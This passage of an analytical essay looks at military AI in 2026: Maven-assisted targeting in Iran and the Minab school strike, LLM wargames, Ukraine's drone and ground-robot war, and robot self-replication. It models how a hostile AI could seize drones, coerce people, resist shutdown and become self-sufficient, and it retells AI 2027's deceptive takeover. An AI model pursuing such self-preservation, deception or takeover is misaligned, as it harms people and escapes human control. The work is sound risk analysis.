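A more aggressive choice is not necessarily a worse one. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options that people received in multi-round training exercises. This comparison can show whether a model acts as a person would, but not which of them chose well, because nobody knows how the crisis would have ended. Models may also behave differently in command than in tests. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) describes a similar effect.

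### Targeting in Iran

Some evidence also comes from the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, reportedly with Anthropic's language model Claude inside it, to help choose targets, and struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure.

The pace then dropped. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Some of these sources count strikes and others count targets, so the daily averages are rough.

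| Period | Approximate number struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 11 | 4,500 | 450 |
| Days 12 to 38 | 7,500 | 280 |

Maven presumably did not become slower during the war. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, how many targets are left and how many of those had been prepared in advance, so the daily totals don't show how much time the AI saved. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said that AI tools cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions, according to DefenseScoop. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how, and how much, American forces were using Maven.

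A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate shows how much there was to check, not how long anyone spent on each target, since many people can check targets at once and can start before a war. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the Pentagon's push for faster AI could overwhelm its planners' ability to validate data.

On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

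Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found too much reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, and the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

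These findings come from officials speaking to reporters, because the Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October. At that time, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay it. The officials describe people working quickly from a bad record and trusting software to catch a mistake that it missed. Nothing they have said establishes that an AI decided to attack a school.

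The campaign also provides little evidence of how an AI commander would do against a human one, because people commanded both sides and the Americans had much stronger air forces.

### Does war give AI enough to work with?

The Minab strike fits an argument that Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay made in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech lists as data about the situation, predictions from that data, judgment about which action serves one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction much easier. This makes good data and clear judgment more valuable to an army, but it may not have enough of either in war.

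In a game such as chess, the board shows where every piece is, the rules define winning, and a program can play millions of games to learn what works. A general doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are and may receive conflicting goals from politicians, and no one can replay the war to learn what works.

An enemy also has good reason to attack what an AI depends on, for example by feeding it false information. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected uncertainty, friction inside military organisations and constant controversy rather than "rapid robotic wars", according to the abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). They also expected people to become more important.

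Current language models weaken part of this argument because they can use a loosely worded order and its background, which older prediction software could use only after someone turned them into numbers. Payne's models also decided what to protect and which risks to accept, so in a sense they supplied their own judgment.

However, the models differed in their judgment. In a crisis over an alliance, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack, and their game ended in 16 turns. A government that let a model exercise judgment would need to know the model's values.

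The data problem has changed less. The best tool in the Air Force's third experiment needed people to prepare its data, and Maven used a record of the Minab site that was years out of date.

Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about armies that serve people, which need people to say what a war is for. A misaligned AI would already have its own aims. If it mainly wanted to stop anyone from switching it off, its goal might be clearer than those of most governments. It would still need good data, which people could deny it by hiding or by deceiving its sensors. This would be much harder if the AI already ran the databases and communications people used to organise.

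### When the commander stops obeying

A fast AI commander helps people while it follows their orders, because their side can act before the enemy does. If it turns against them, it can act before they respond. In the missile example, software that follows orders cuts the engagement from 60 seconds to 10. But if the software fires at a friendly aircraft, a crew that starts deciding when the engagement begins and needs 50 seconds will finish 40 seconds after the shot.

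On the ground, the same change would help a hostile AI much less. Instant planning shortened the 24-hour operation by only four hours, so people would still have 20 hours to notice the attack and respond, if they could see what was happening. The AI could also have spent months secretly preparing its first move, so fast planning would add little at the start. It would matter more once people fought back, because the AI could change every unit's orders at once while human officers were still finding out what had gone wrong.

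By then, the officers might have few staff left to help them command. If 20 people using Maven can do the work of 2,000, an army has an obvious reason to keep the 20 and reassign the rest. When the software stops working for them, those 20 have to do the work of 2,000 themselves, perhaps with a map that the AI has falsified. The 2,501 commanders in the earlier example would have slowed the army, but they could have carried on without the software, and any of them could have questioned an order.

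Maven does not have this sort of power. If it somehow became hostile, it could recommend the wrong targets or leave out the right ones, but it would still depend on people to approve the strikes and carry them out.

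## What could drone swarms do against people, and where do they fall short?

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what drones can do to people who are fighting back. Both sides rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. Drones have killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, yet neither side has won.

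### Output and casualties

Estimates of Ukraine's drone output differ by millions. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as capacity, meaning what factories could build with enough money and parts. In November, РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* put that year's output of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million.

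Independent analysts put the total much lower, at about 4 million flying and naval drones in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*. The lower figures fit better with the industry's own account. LB.ua's *Drone Deal між Україною та США* (2026) reports that Ukrainian arms makers as a whole were working at 30% to 40% of capacity in July because the government could not pay for more orders.

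The figures for Russia, which both come from Ukraine, its enemy, are even further apart. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in May that Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, as Censor.NET reported in *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. But TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates of only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year.

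Sources agree more about casualties. Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) adds that drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties that Ukraine claimed in September, or 71%. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January that drones cause 70% to 80% of casualties on both sides, according to Dagens' *one kind of weapon is responsible for 3 in 4 casualties*. The 95% figure given by Fedorov, the former defence minister, is for strikes rather than casualties, according to Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

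Ukraine says it has video of every drone casualty in its count. But its units earn points for verified hits and can exchange them for more drones and other equipment, which gives them a reason to overclaim. Brave1, which verifies the hits, is also part of the Ukrainian defence effort. The figure of 302,000 could therefore be too high, though Latvia's estimate suggests the share is about right.

### Who steers the drones

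Pilots still fly most of these drones, but software increasingly takes over for the last stretch of the flight. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026. Even after that rise, they could still be a small share of all strikes.

Brave1 and the defence ministry tested this kind of guidance in their first large trial against moving ground targets. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed, according to РБК-Україна's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. The trial did not test the much harder task of deciding whether a vehicle should be hit.

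Jamming is the main reason for letting software finish an attack without an operator. Otherwise, a drone that loses its radio link just before impact will probably miss. However, an expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

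A pilot can also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it as it flies. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

The two solutions differ in how easily a hostile AI could take over the drones. A cable leads back to a control station, where a crew could notice that something was wrong and unplug it. The AI might only need to give an autonomous drone new instructions. So ten million cable drones could be much harder for an AI to take over than one million autonomous ones.

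### Many drones or a swarm

Numbers alone do not make a swarm, because the drones also have to cooperate. Suppose that 100 drones attack 100 parked trucks, and that a drone always destroys the truck it attacks. If each drone picks a truck at random, several drones will sometimes pick the same one, while other trucks escape. On average:

Trucks destroyed = 100 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 63

A swarm could divide the targets among its drones and destroy all 100. Human pilots can also do this by talking or using a common map, but the attacker needs many pilots, and they need time to talk.

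The drones also need communications to cooperate. If the defender jams the links between them, the 100 drones would act separately and destroy about 63 trucks. A false report could hurt the swarm more than jamming, since every drone that received it might act on it.

The Israeli military used small drone swarms in Gaza in May 2021 to locate, identify and strike targets, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023). The paper also describes an American experiment in which aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones, which made decisions together and changed formation.

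Ukraine's published totals count drones, missions and targets, so they can't show whether swarms have fought there. Hundreds of drones may attack in one night without cooperating, because each can follow its own route programmed before launch. The war is therefore much better evidence of what millions of drones can do than of what they could do if they cooperated.

### Finding and striking

Drones are very good at the first two things a victor has to do. Near the front in Ukraine, they have created a "kill zone" about 20 kilometres deep where almost anything that moves is in danger. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones easily spot them and cost much less than the tanks they destroy. Ukraine claimed nearly 357,000 drone missions and more than 160,700 verified hits in April 2026.

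Some drones fly much farther. TechRadar reports Ukrainian strikes more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia. Longer range usually costs more money, because the drone needs more fuel or a bigger battery, which leaves less room for explosives unless the drone is larger. A Russian long-range drone of the Shahed type costs an estimated $20,000 to $70,000, according to Trud's *Мащабно производство*.

An AI fighting a whole population would also have more trouble finding its targets than either army in Ukraine does. Soldiers there have to cross open ground towards an enemy whose position they know. People resisting an AI could stay indoors, travel in ordinary cars and mix with people who weren't resisting. Drones could still kill them, but someone or something would first have to identify them. This would be much easier for an AI that controlled phone networks and street cameras.

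Bad weather sometimes helps the defenders. Fog can hide a target from a camera, and strong wind or ice can bring down a small aircraft. Automatic guidance helps drones a little in these conditions. According to РБК-Україна's account of the trial, interceptor drones can now home in on an incoming drone despite bad weather or jamming, once an operator has locked on to it.

Defenders also shoot down many drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine now stops 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, so about 45 of every 100 get through. It also reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. According to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026), Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia is ordering more than 100,000 drones this year to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Once a defender runs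 out of interceptors, more drones get through.

Defences against drone swarms might work less well if an AI controlled the swarm. Interceptors are drones too, and they rely on the same kind of guidance software as the attacking drones. An AI that had hacked both could launch the attack and keep the interceptors from taking off.

### Holding ground

Drones make a place dangerous for others to occupy, but that doesn't amount to occupying it. Latvia's intelligence service concluded that drones have made the war in Ukraine more dynamic at the tactical level but reduced the chance of a strategic breakthrough by either side. Russia captured only 4,831 square kilometres in 2025, or about 0.8% of Ukraine, according to an Institute for the Study of War estimate cited in Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026).

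To control a town, an occupier has to search buildings, guard bridges, detain people and stay there. A flying drone can do almost none of this. It can watch a street and attack whoever appears, but this drains its batteries quickly.

Suppose a small drone can fly for 30 minutes and spends 10 of them getting to and from a street. That leaves 20 minutes to watch the street, so keeping one drone over it 24 hours a day takes 72 flights. A city with 1,000 streets would need 72,000 flights a day, about six times the 11,900 missions a day that Ukraine flew along the entire front in April.

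The AI could save a lot of power by parking drones on roofs, or by using fixed cameras and sending a drone only when it saw something. It wouldn't have to watch every street, because people might stay at home if they thought a drone could arrive at any time. But people who stayed at home wouldn't necessarily obey orders, and if the AI needed the water system repaired or a barricade removed, it would still have to get somebody to do it.

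### Supply, repair and replacement

An FPV drone usually destroys itself when it hits something, so an army has to replace it instead of repairing it. Drone armies have therefore replaced much of their maintenance work with manufacturing.

Drones still need many people near the front to charge batteries, attach explosives and carry them to launch sites. Ground robots, mostly under human control, now do some of the carrying. The commander of Ukraine's drone branch told The Economist that his units cause more than a third of Russian losses with 2% of the armed forces' personnel, according to Dagens. Russia is expanding its own drone branch from 80,000 people to a planned 165,500 in 2026 and nearly 210,000 by 2030, as Syrskyi said in UNN's *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones, producing over 400 UAVs daily*. A hostile AI could replace the pilots with software, but software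 alone couldn't do the physical work, such as charging batteries.

The factories are an even bigger problem for it. Suppose that an AI seizes a reserve of 500,000 drones, and that the workers who build new ones stop work, either because they refuse to help or because somebody has cut off the electricity. How long the reserve lasts depends on how fast the AI uses it:

Days of supply = drones in reserve ÷ (drones used per day − drones built per day)

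By the independent estimate, Ukraine built 4 million drones in 2025, or about 11,000 a day. An army using drones at that rate would exhaust the reserve in about 46 days if no more were built. At the rates implied by higher estimates of Ukraine's production, the reserve would run out sooner.

| Rate of use | Drones per day | How long 500,000 last |
|---|---|---|
| A slow campaign | 1,000 | 500 days |
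| 4 million a year | 11,000 | 46 days |
| 5.5 million a year | 15,000 | 33 days |
| 10 million a year | 27,000 | 18 days |

The size of the reserve is invented. Production is also only a rough guide to how many drones are used, because some sit in warehouses and many scouting drones are reused. Ukraine's 11,900 missions a day in April therefore don't mean that it lost 11,900 drones a day.

An AI could stretch its supply by fighting less intensely than Ukraine does, as in the first row, and 1,000 well-chosen strikes a day for over a year could still do terrible damage. It could also keep some factories going. If they made half the drones it used at the 4-million rate, the reserve would last 91 days instead of 46, and if they made all of them, the reserve would never run out. An AI that captured drones would therefore have good reason to capture the factories too and keep people working in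 them.

### Could drones be weapons of mass destruction?

The strongest case for fearing drones by themselves comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. In 2020 he argued that some autonomous weapons should be classed as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological arms. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many others with little organisation behind them. Tiny drones that each find and kill one person would qualify because one person could launch 100,000 of them, whereas killing more people with rifles or tanks takes more soldiers.

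Aguirre thought factories could eventually make such drones for about $100 each. If half of them succeeded, each death would take two drones, costing $200. Doubling this to cover delivery gives $400 per death, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compare this with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead.

They nevertheless found it unlikely that autonomous weapons would cause a global catastrophe in the near future. By this they meant at least a million deaths, across several regions of the world, within anything from minutes to several years. They gave three main reasons:

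- **Production was too small.** A 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes expected the world to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade.
- **The smallest drones were too weak.** A factory might turn out millions of insect-sized machines, but limits on power, range and payload would probably restrict them to scouting.
- **States had other options.** Drones did not look like a cheaper way to kill people than existing weapons of mass destruction, and a government that wanted to kill a million people could use those instead.

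Drone production since then has greatly weakened the first reason. Even the low estimate for Ukraine in 2025 is almost 50 times the number of military drones that Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years, though Janes was probably thinking of larger and more expensive aircraft. Maas and colleagues also said that a catastrophe could become possible if all the world's commercial drone factories switched to making weapons. Those factories were then selling about 5 million consumer drones a year, and Ukraine alone may now make that many drones for war.

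At Aguirre's success rate, a million deaths would take 2 million drones, or six months of Ukrainian output at the 2025 rate. His rate looks very optimistic for the attacker, though. Between January and late October 2026, Ukraine would have built about 4.5 million drones at the independent analysts' rate, or 8.2 million at Zelensky's. That is 15 to 27 drones built for each of the 302,000 soldiers killed or badly wounded. At that rate, a million casualties would take 15 to 27 million drones, and some of those people would survive.

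Neither calculation predicts what drones would do to civilians. Ukraine uses many of its drones to scout or to hit vehicles, and the people it targets are soldiers who know how to hide. Civilians caught in the open would be much easier to kill. The reserve of 500,000 drones could cause roughly 19,000 to 33,000 casualties at the Ukrainian rate, or 250,000 deaths at Aguirre's. An attack on even the lower scale would be horrifying, but it would not leave a country of tens of millions unable to resist.

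Maas and colleagues underestimated how quickly drone production could grow, but they did say their finding held unless political, economic or technological conditions changed. They added that a state expecting a war with a strong rival might build far more drones. Their argument about delivery still holds. Most of Ukraine's drones work within tens of kilometres of whoever launches them, while a global catastrophe would need them on several continents. Two million long-range drones at $20,000 each would cost $40 billion, 100 times the cost of killing a million people by Aguirre's method, although each drone carries a bigger warhead and could kill more than one person.

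Their third reason applies better to governments than to a hostile AI. The price of the drones would not matter to an AI that had stolen them, and such an AI might have no nuclear weapons to use instead. Delivery might also be easier if many countries already stored autonomous drones near their own cities. I would therefore put more weight on where armies keep these drones, and on how many of them share the same software, than on how many drones factories can make.

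Even then, mass killing might not be enough to win. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global risks whom Maas and colleagues cite, thought drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only under quite specific conditions, including very low prices and weak defences. He doubted they would ever threaten humanity's existence, but thought they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a large enough war.

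### What an AI could do with drones alone

Drones could help a hostile AI most by giving it time. If it surrounded a data centre with a kill zone like the one in Ukraine, soldiers would find it very hard to get within 20 kilometres. This would provide much of the secure base that Karnofsky's AIs need. But people could still fire missiles from farther away or cut the power lines, and the zone would last only while the AI had drones to fill it.

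An AI could also kill particular people. In November 2020, assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, with a machine gun fired from more than 1,000 miles away. According to Maas and colleagues, AI corrected for a delay of more than 1.5 seconds between the operator and the gun. An AI that killed a president and several generals in the same hour might paralyse a government just when it needed to act. But governments can replace their leaders, and a new president would have no more reason to surrender than the old one did.

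The AI might do better by threatening people than by killing them, though the war in Ukraine suggests that whole countries are hard to coerce. By Ukraine's count, Russia had lost 1,292,170 soldiers killed or seriously wounded by 26 March 2026, yet it launched a new offensive that spring. Ukraine has kept fighting too, even though Russia sent an average of 166 Shahed-type drones a day against it in December 2025. But allies have sent Ukraine weapons from places that Russia was not attacking, and people might have no such help in a war against AI. An engineer about to switch off a data centre might also give in to a threat that a nation would resist.

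If the threats worked, the AI could use its drones to force people to build more of them. If the threats failed, its force would be strongest on the first day and weaken every day after that. People who survived the first few weeks could win by keeping the factories shut.

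## What would a general-purpose robot force add?

An army of drones can't replace its losses once the drone factories close. People who object to worrying about military robots often make a similar point. They argue that a weapon that goes wrong might kill people, but humanity would survive because the weapon can't repair itself, copy itself or make long-term plans.

The objection is right about every military robot in use today, and it is also a useful test of future ones. Strategic AI could do the planning, and a general-purpose robot force could repair and copy its own machines. No single robot would need every skill, because an armed robot could rely on another to repair it.

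### Why a hostile AI would want to be self-sufficient

A self-sufficient AI could keep itself running without human workers. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about how soon that might happen between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years. Cotra uses a stricter definition, under which the AI population must also keep growing. If a plague killed every human, AIs that met her definition would run the power plants, repair whatever broke and mine the quartz for their next chips.

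People do nearly all of this today, so an AI that went to war with them could lose its electricity. Other shortages would take longer to hurt it. Robots need spare parts within weeks or months, but computer chips usually last for years. An AI could therefore attack before it was fully self-sufficient and try to get the chip factories working before its chips wore out.

Lee's view of chip factories makes this look like a bad gamble. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. He says thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AIs on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable. AIs might also become good enough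 learners to work it out by trial and error.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

An AI could also win by ruling the people it depends on. Shulman told Patel that an AI's servers are vulnerable to physical attack until it either has something robust that doesn't rely on humans or controls human society. Controlling society wouldn't help for long if the AI meant to kill everyone, so Cotra, like Vermeer's team, thinks extinction would probably require self-sufficiency.

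### Four forces compared

The table compares four kinds of force on the tasks a victor has to do. The last column describes a force that nobody has built.

| Task | Remotely flown drones | Autonomous swarm | Today's ground robots | General-purpose robot force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the enemy | Yes, with pilots | Yes | Sometimes, with operators | Yes |
| Strike | Yes, with pilots | Yes | Sometimes, with operators | Yes |
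| Hold ground | No, but can make it deadly to enter | No, but can make it deadly to enter | A single position, with regular servicing | Yes |
| Move supplies | Small loads | Small loads | Yes, but people load them | Yes |
| Repair machines | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replace losses | No | No | No | Yes, if it also controls mines, power and chip factories |

Replacing pilots with software improves the first two rows but doesn't change the last two. Only the general-purpose force changes those. It could reopen the factories, so people could no longer win just by keeping them shut, and waiting would make things worse.

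### How growth works, and what stops it

If robots can build robots, their number can grow like this:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

N0 is the initial number of robots, t is the time elapsed, and d is the doubling time. If the number doubles every 12 months, 100,000 robots become about 100 million in ten years, or in two and a half years if it doubles every 3 months.

Most of the robots would arrive near the end. After seven of those ten years there would be only 12.8 million, about an eighth of the final number. People would have three more years to react before the force reached 100 million, but only nine months if it doubled every three months.

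The formula assumes that the robots can make or obtain everything they need, so it fails if even one part is missing. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that the first part of a humanoid robot to run out would probably be the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If the world's entire current output went into humanoids, it would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

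Suppose robots can do everything except make reducers, and human workers keep making enough reducers for 500,000 robots a year. A force that starts at 100,000 robots and doubles annually reaches that limit in its fourth year. After ten years it has 4.3 million robots, compared with 102 million if it had kept doubling.

If the workers walk out at the end of the fourth year, when there are 1.3 million robots, growth stops at once. If a fifth of the remaining robots wear out each year, about 670,000 are left three years later.

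Reducers may not be a bottleneck for long. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand soared. Reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do, so chips would probably be harder for a hostile AI to replace.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks such gaps matter less than people expect. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more people.

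That is a good argument about a peacetime economy, but it assumes that people keep working. In a war, they could stop all production by refusing to do the one remaining task. Even an economy that was 95% automated and 20 times its present size might be unable to fight the people who did the other 5% of the work.

### How fast could robots double?

*The industrial explosion*, from the research group Forethought, estimates how long it would take the number of robots to double if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. Its two methods both assume today's physical technology and cheap AI labour.

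The first compares the value of factories and machines with the value they add each year:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital it used. If all of that value went into more physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make the doubling two to four times faster.

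The second method estimates how soon a humanoid could earn the cost of building another. A simple calculation gives about five months. Allowing for other constraints raises this to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour brings it back to about a year or less. The paper's overall estimate is tentative and more cautious than either calculation, with early doublings taking a few years rather than months or decades.

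Binder uses American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly an economy could grow if machines supplied all its labour and it reinvested its output. He gets a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat under two years once he includes construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

These figures are for an economy that is already automated. Building one would take time because today's economy has few suitable robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder thinks overall production would take several years to double at first, and that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two.

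One reason to doubt such rapid growth is that finding a mineral deposit, getting permission to mine it and building the mine can take well over a decade. Rapid growth would also drive up the price of land, materials and borrowed money.

Slow construction doesn't have to lengthen the doubling time by the same amount. If a mine took three years to build and the robots doubled every year, they could start building seven new mines for each existing one. Three years later, there would be eight times as many robots and mines. But the robots would need to find the deposits in advance and put a lot of labour into mines that were not yet producing anything.

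*The industrial explosion* calls resource limits an important subject for further research but suggests they probably won't stop growth, since people have got around past shortages. Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would slow growth only a little.

Lee's doubts come from watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw simple wheeled delivery robots that seemed to work well on a university campus, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company that made them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with every necessary human ability to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots.

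All these estimates depend on when capable robots arrive. The economic calculations mostly assume that AI can already do the work, which Lee largely disputes. Someone could accept Binder's one-year doubling time and still expect no robot force for decades.

### Robots in use in 2026

Ukrainian forces completed a record 31,398 missions with ground robots in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). That is roughly one mission a day for every kilometre of the front. The vast majority were simple supply runs. Units earn points for successful missions, as they do for drone strikes.

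The robots typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that the defence ministry had already ordered more than 22,000 of them that year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, and that trained operators are still needed.

Robots have sometimes done infantry work too. In late 2025, a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it, though it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours (Kirichenko, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, 2026). News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) describes two attacks in spring 2026 in which Ukraine says robots and drones took or cleared a Russian position without infantry.

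These operations were small, and the accounts come from one side in the war. Kirichenko writes that soldiers still have to clear and hold ground when small Russian groups slip into towns. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that the technology can't yet replace people on a large scale.

### What humanoids can do

Humanoids matter here because mines, power plants and workshops are designed for human bodies. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Most humanoids could not do much useful work. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms that year, which do a great deal of useful work but are bolted in place.

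Demonstrations are more impressive. Binder notes that AI-controlled machines can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These tasks don't show that a robot could repair a transformer outdoors in winter with a low battery and a rusted bolt.

Factories also want machines that almost never stop. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* says that 99% reliability means about five hours of downtime a month, while many industrial customers expect 99.99%, or about three minutes. The humanoid maker Agility said it had reached 99.99% in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work.

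Reliability would matter even more if robots had to maintain one another. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and another robot needs 50 hours to fix it. Repair work wears robots out too, so half their labour would go on repairs. If each repair took 100 hours, even a large force would have no time for anything else, including building new robots.

Cotra and Binder think the main problem with robots is poor control. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that people with simple hook-shaped artificial hands can farm and weld. If they are right, better AI could quickly make existing machines much more useful.

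Lee thinks robots' bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, heal after small injuries and work for decades. Remote-controlled robots are rare in ordinary jobs, which also suggests that the bodies fall short. If robots lacked only a human brain, companies could hire people in poor countries to steer them over the internet. Binder explains the rarity by saying that remote control was worth the trouble only where people couldn't go in person. That may have been true in the past, but low wages abroad ought to make it worthwhile in more places now.

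### The build-up in AI 2027

The best-known story about a robot build-up is AI 2027, a detailed scenario co-written by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In its worse ending, a misaligned superintelligence called Agent-5 is advising the American government by 2028. It tells military leaders that China is developing terrifying weapons, and China's AI tells leaders in Beijing the same about the United States.

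Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay. Agent-5 directs these workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the new capacity is used to expand production further. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

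In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one that is supposed to serve everybody, but the AIs have secretly designed it to serve themselves. It waits until mid-2030, then kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

The robots do only a small part of the killing. They contribute mainly by taking over people's work beforehand. If the AI had released the same weapons in 2028, it would have killed the workers who were building its factories.

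A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought that if demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They thought that making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Even in China, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or 6 to 9 at best.

The numbers aren't directly comparable, because AI 2027 also counts other kinds of robot, and Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion. Still, AI 2027 requires a superintelligence to overcome in one year most of the delays that Denain and Rivière expect to take about three years. Kokotajlo has also started to think the scenario's dates are early, and by September 2025 his median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2029.

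He described the first stage of the build-up to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that month. A company with a superintelligence could convert car factories, which already use similar parts and materials, and pay millions of people to work for it. Each worker would be what he called a "moist robot", who wouldn't need to know anything about construction because an AI would watch through their phone and tell them where each part went.

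Good instructions can raise people's output only so far. *The industrial explosion* cites studies of mostly manual jobs suggesting that a worker better than 99.9% of the others produces only 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. It roughly estimates that AI direction could double individual workers' output, and that better-run companies could triple output on top of that.

Coaching could matter more because it widens the pool of possible workers than because it speeds them up. An AI that can guide a beginner through a repair no longer depends on the few experts who know how to do it. If those experts refused to help, the AI could hire almost any able-bodied person instead.

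### Civilian robots could do much of the work

A government could refuse to build a robot army and still give a hostile AI most of what it needed. Mining trucks, robotic arms and machines that repair power lines would help the AI become self-sufficient, even if none of them were weapons. A civilian robot economy could do the last three tasks in the comparison table, while an army without that economy would have trouble with all three.

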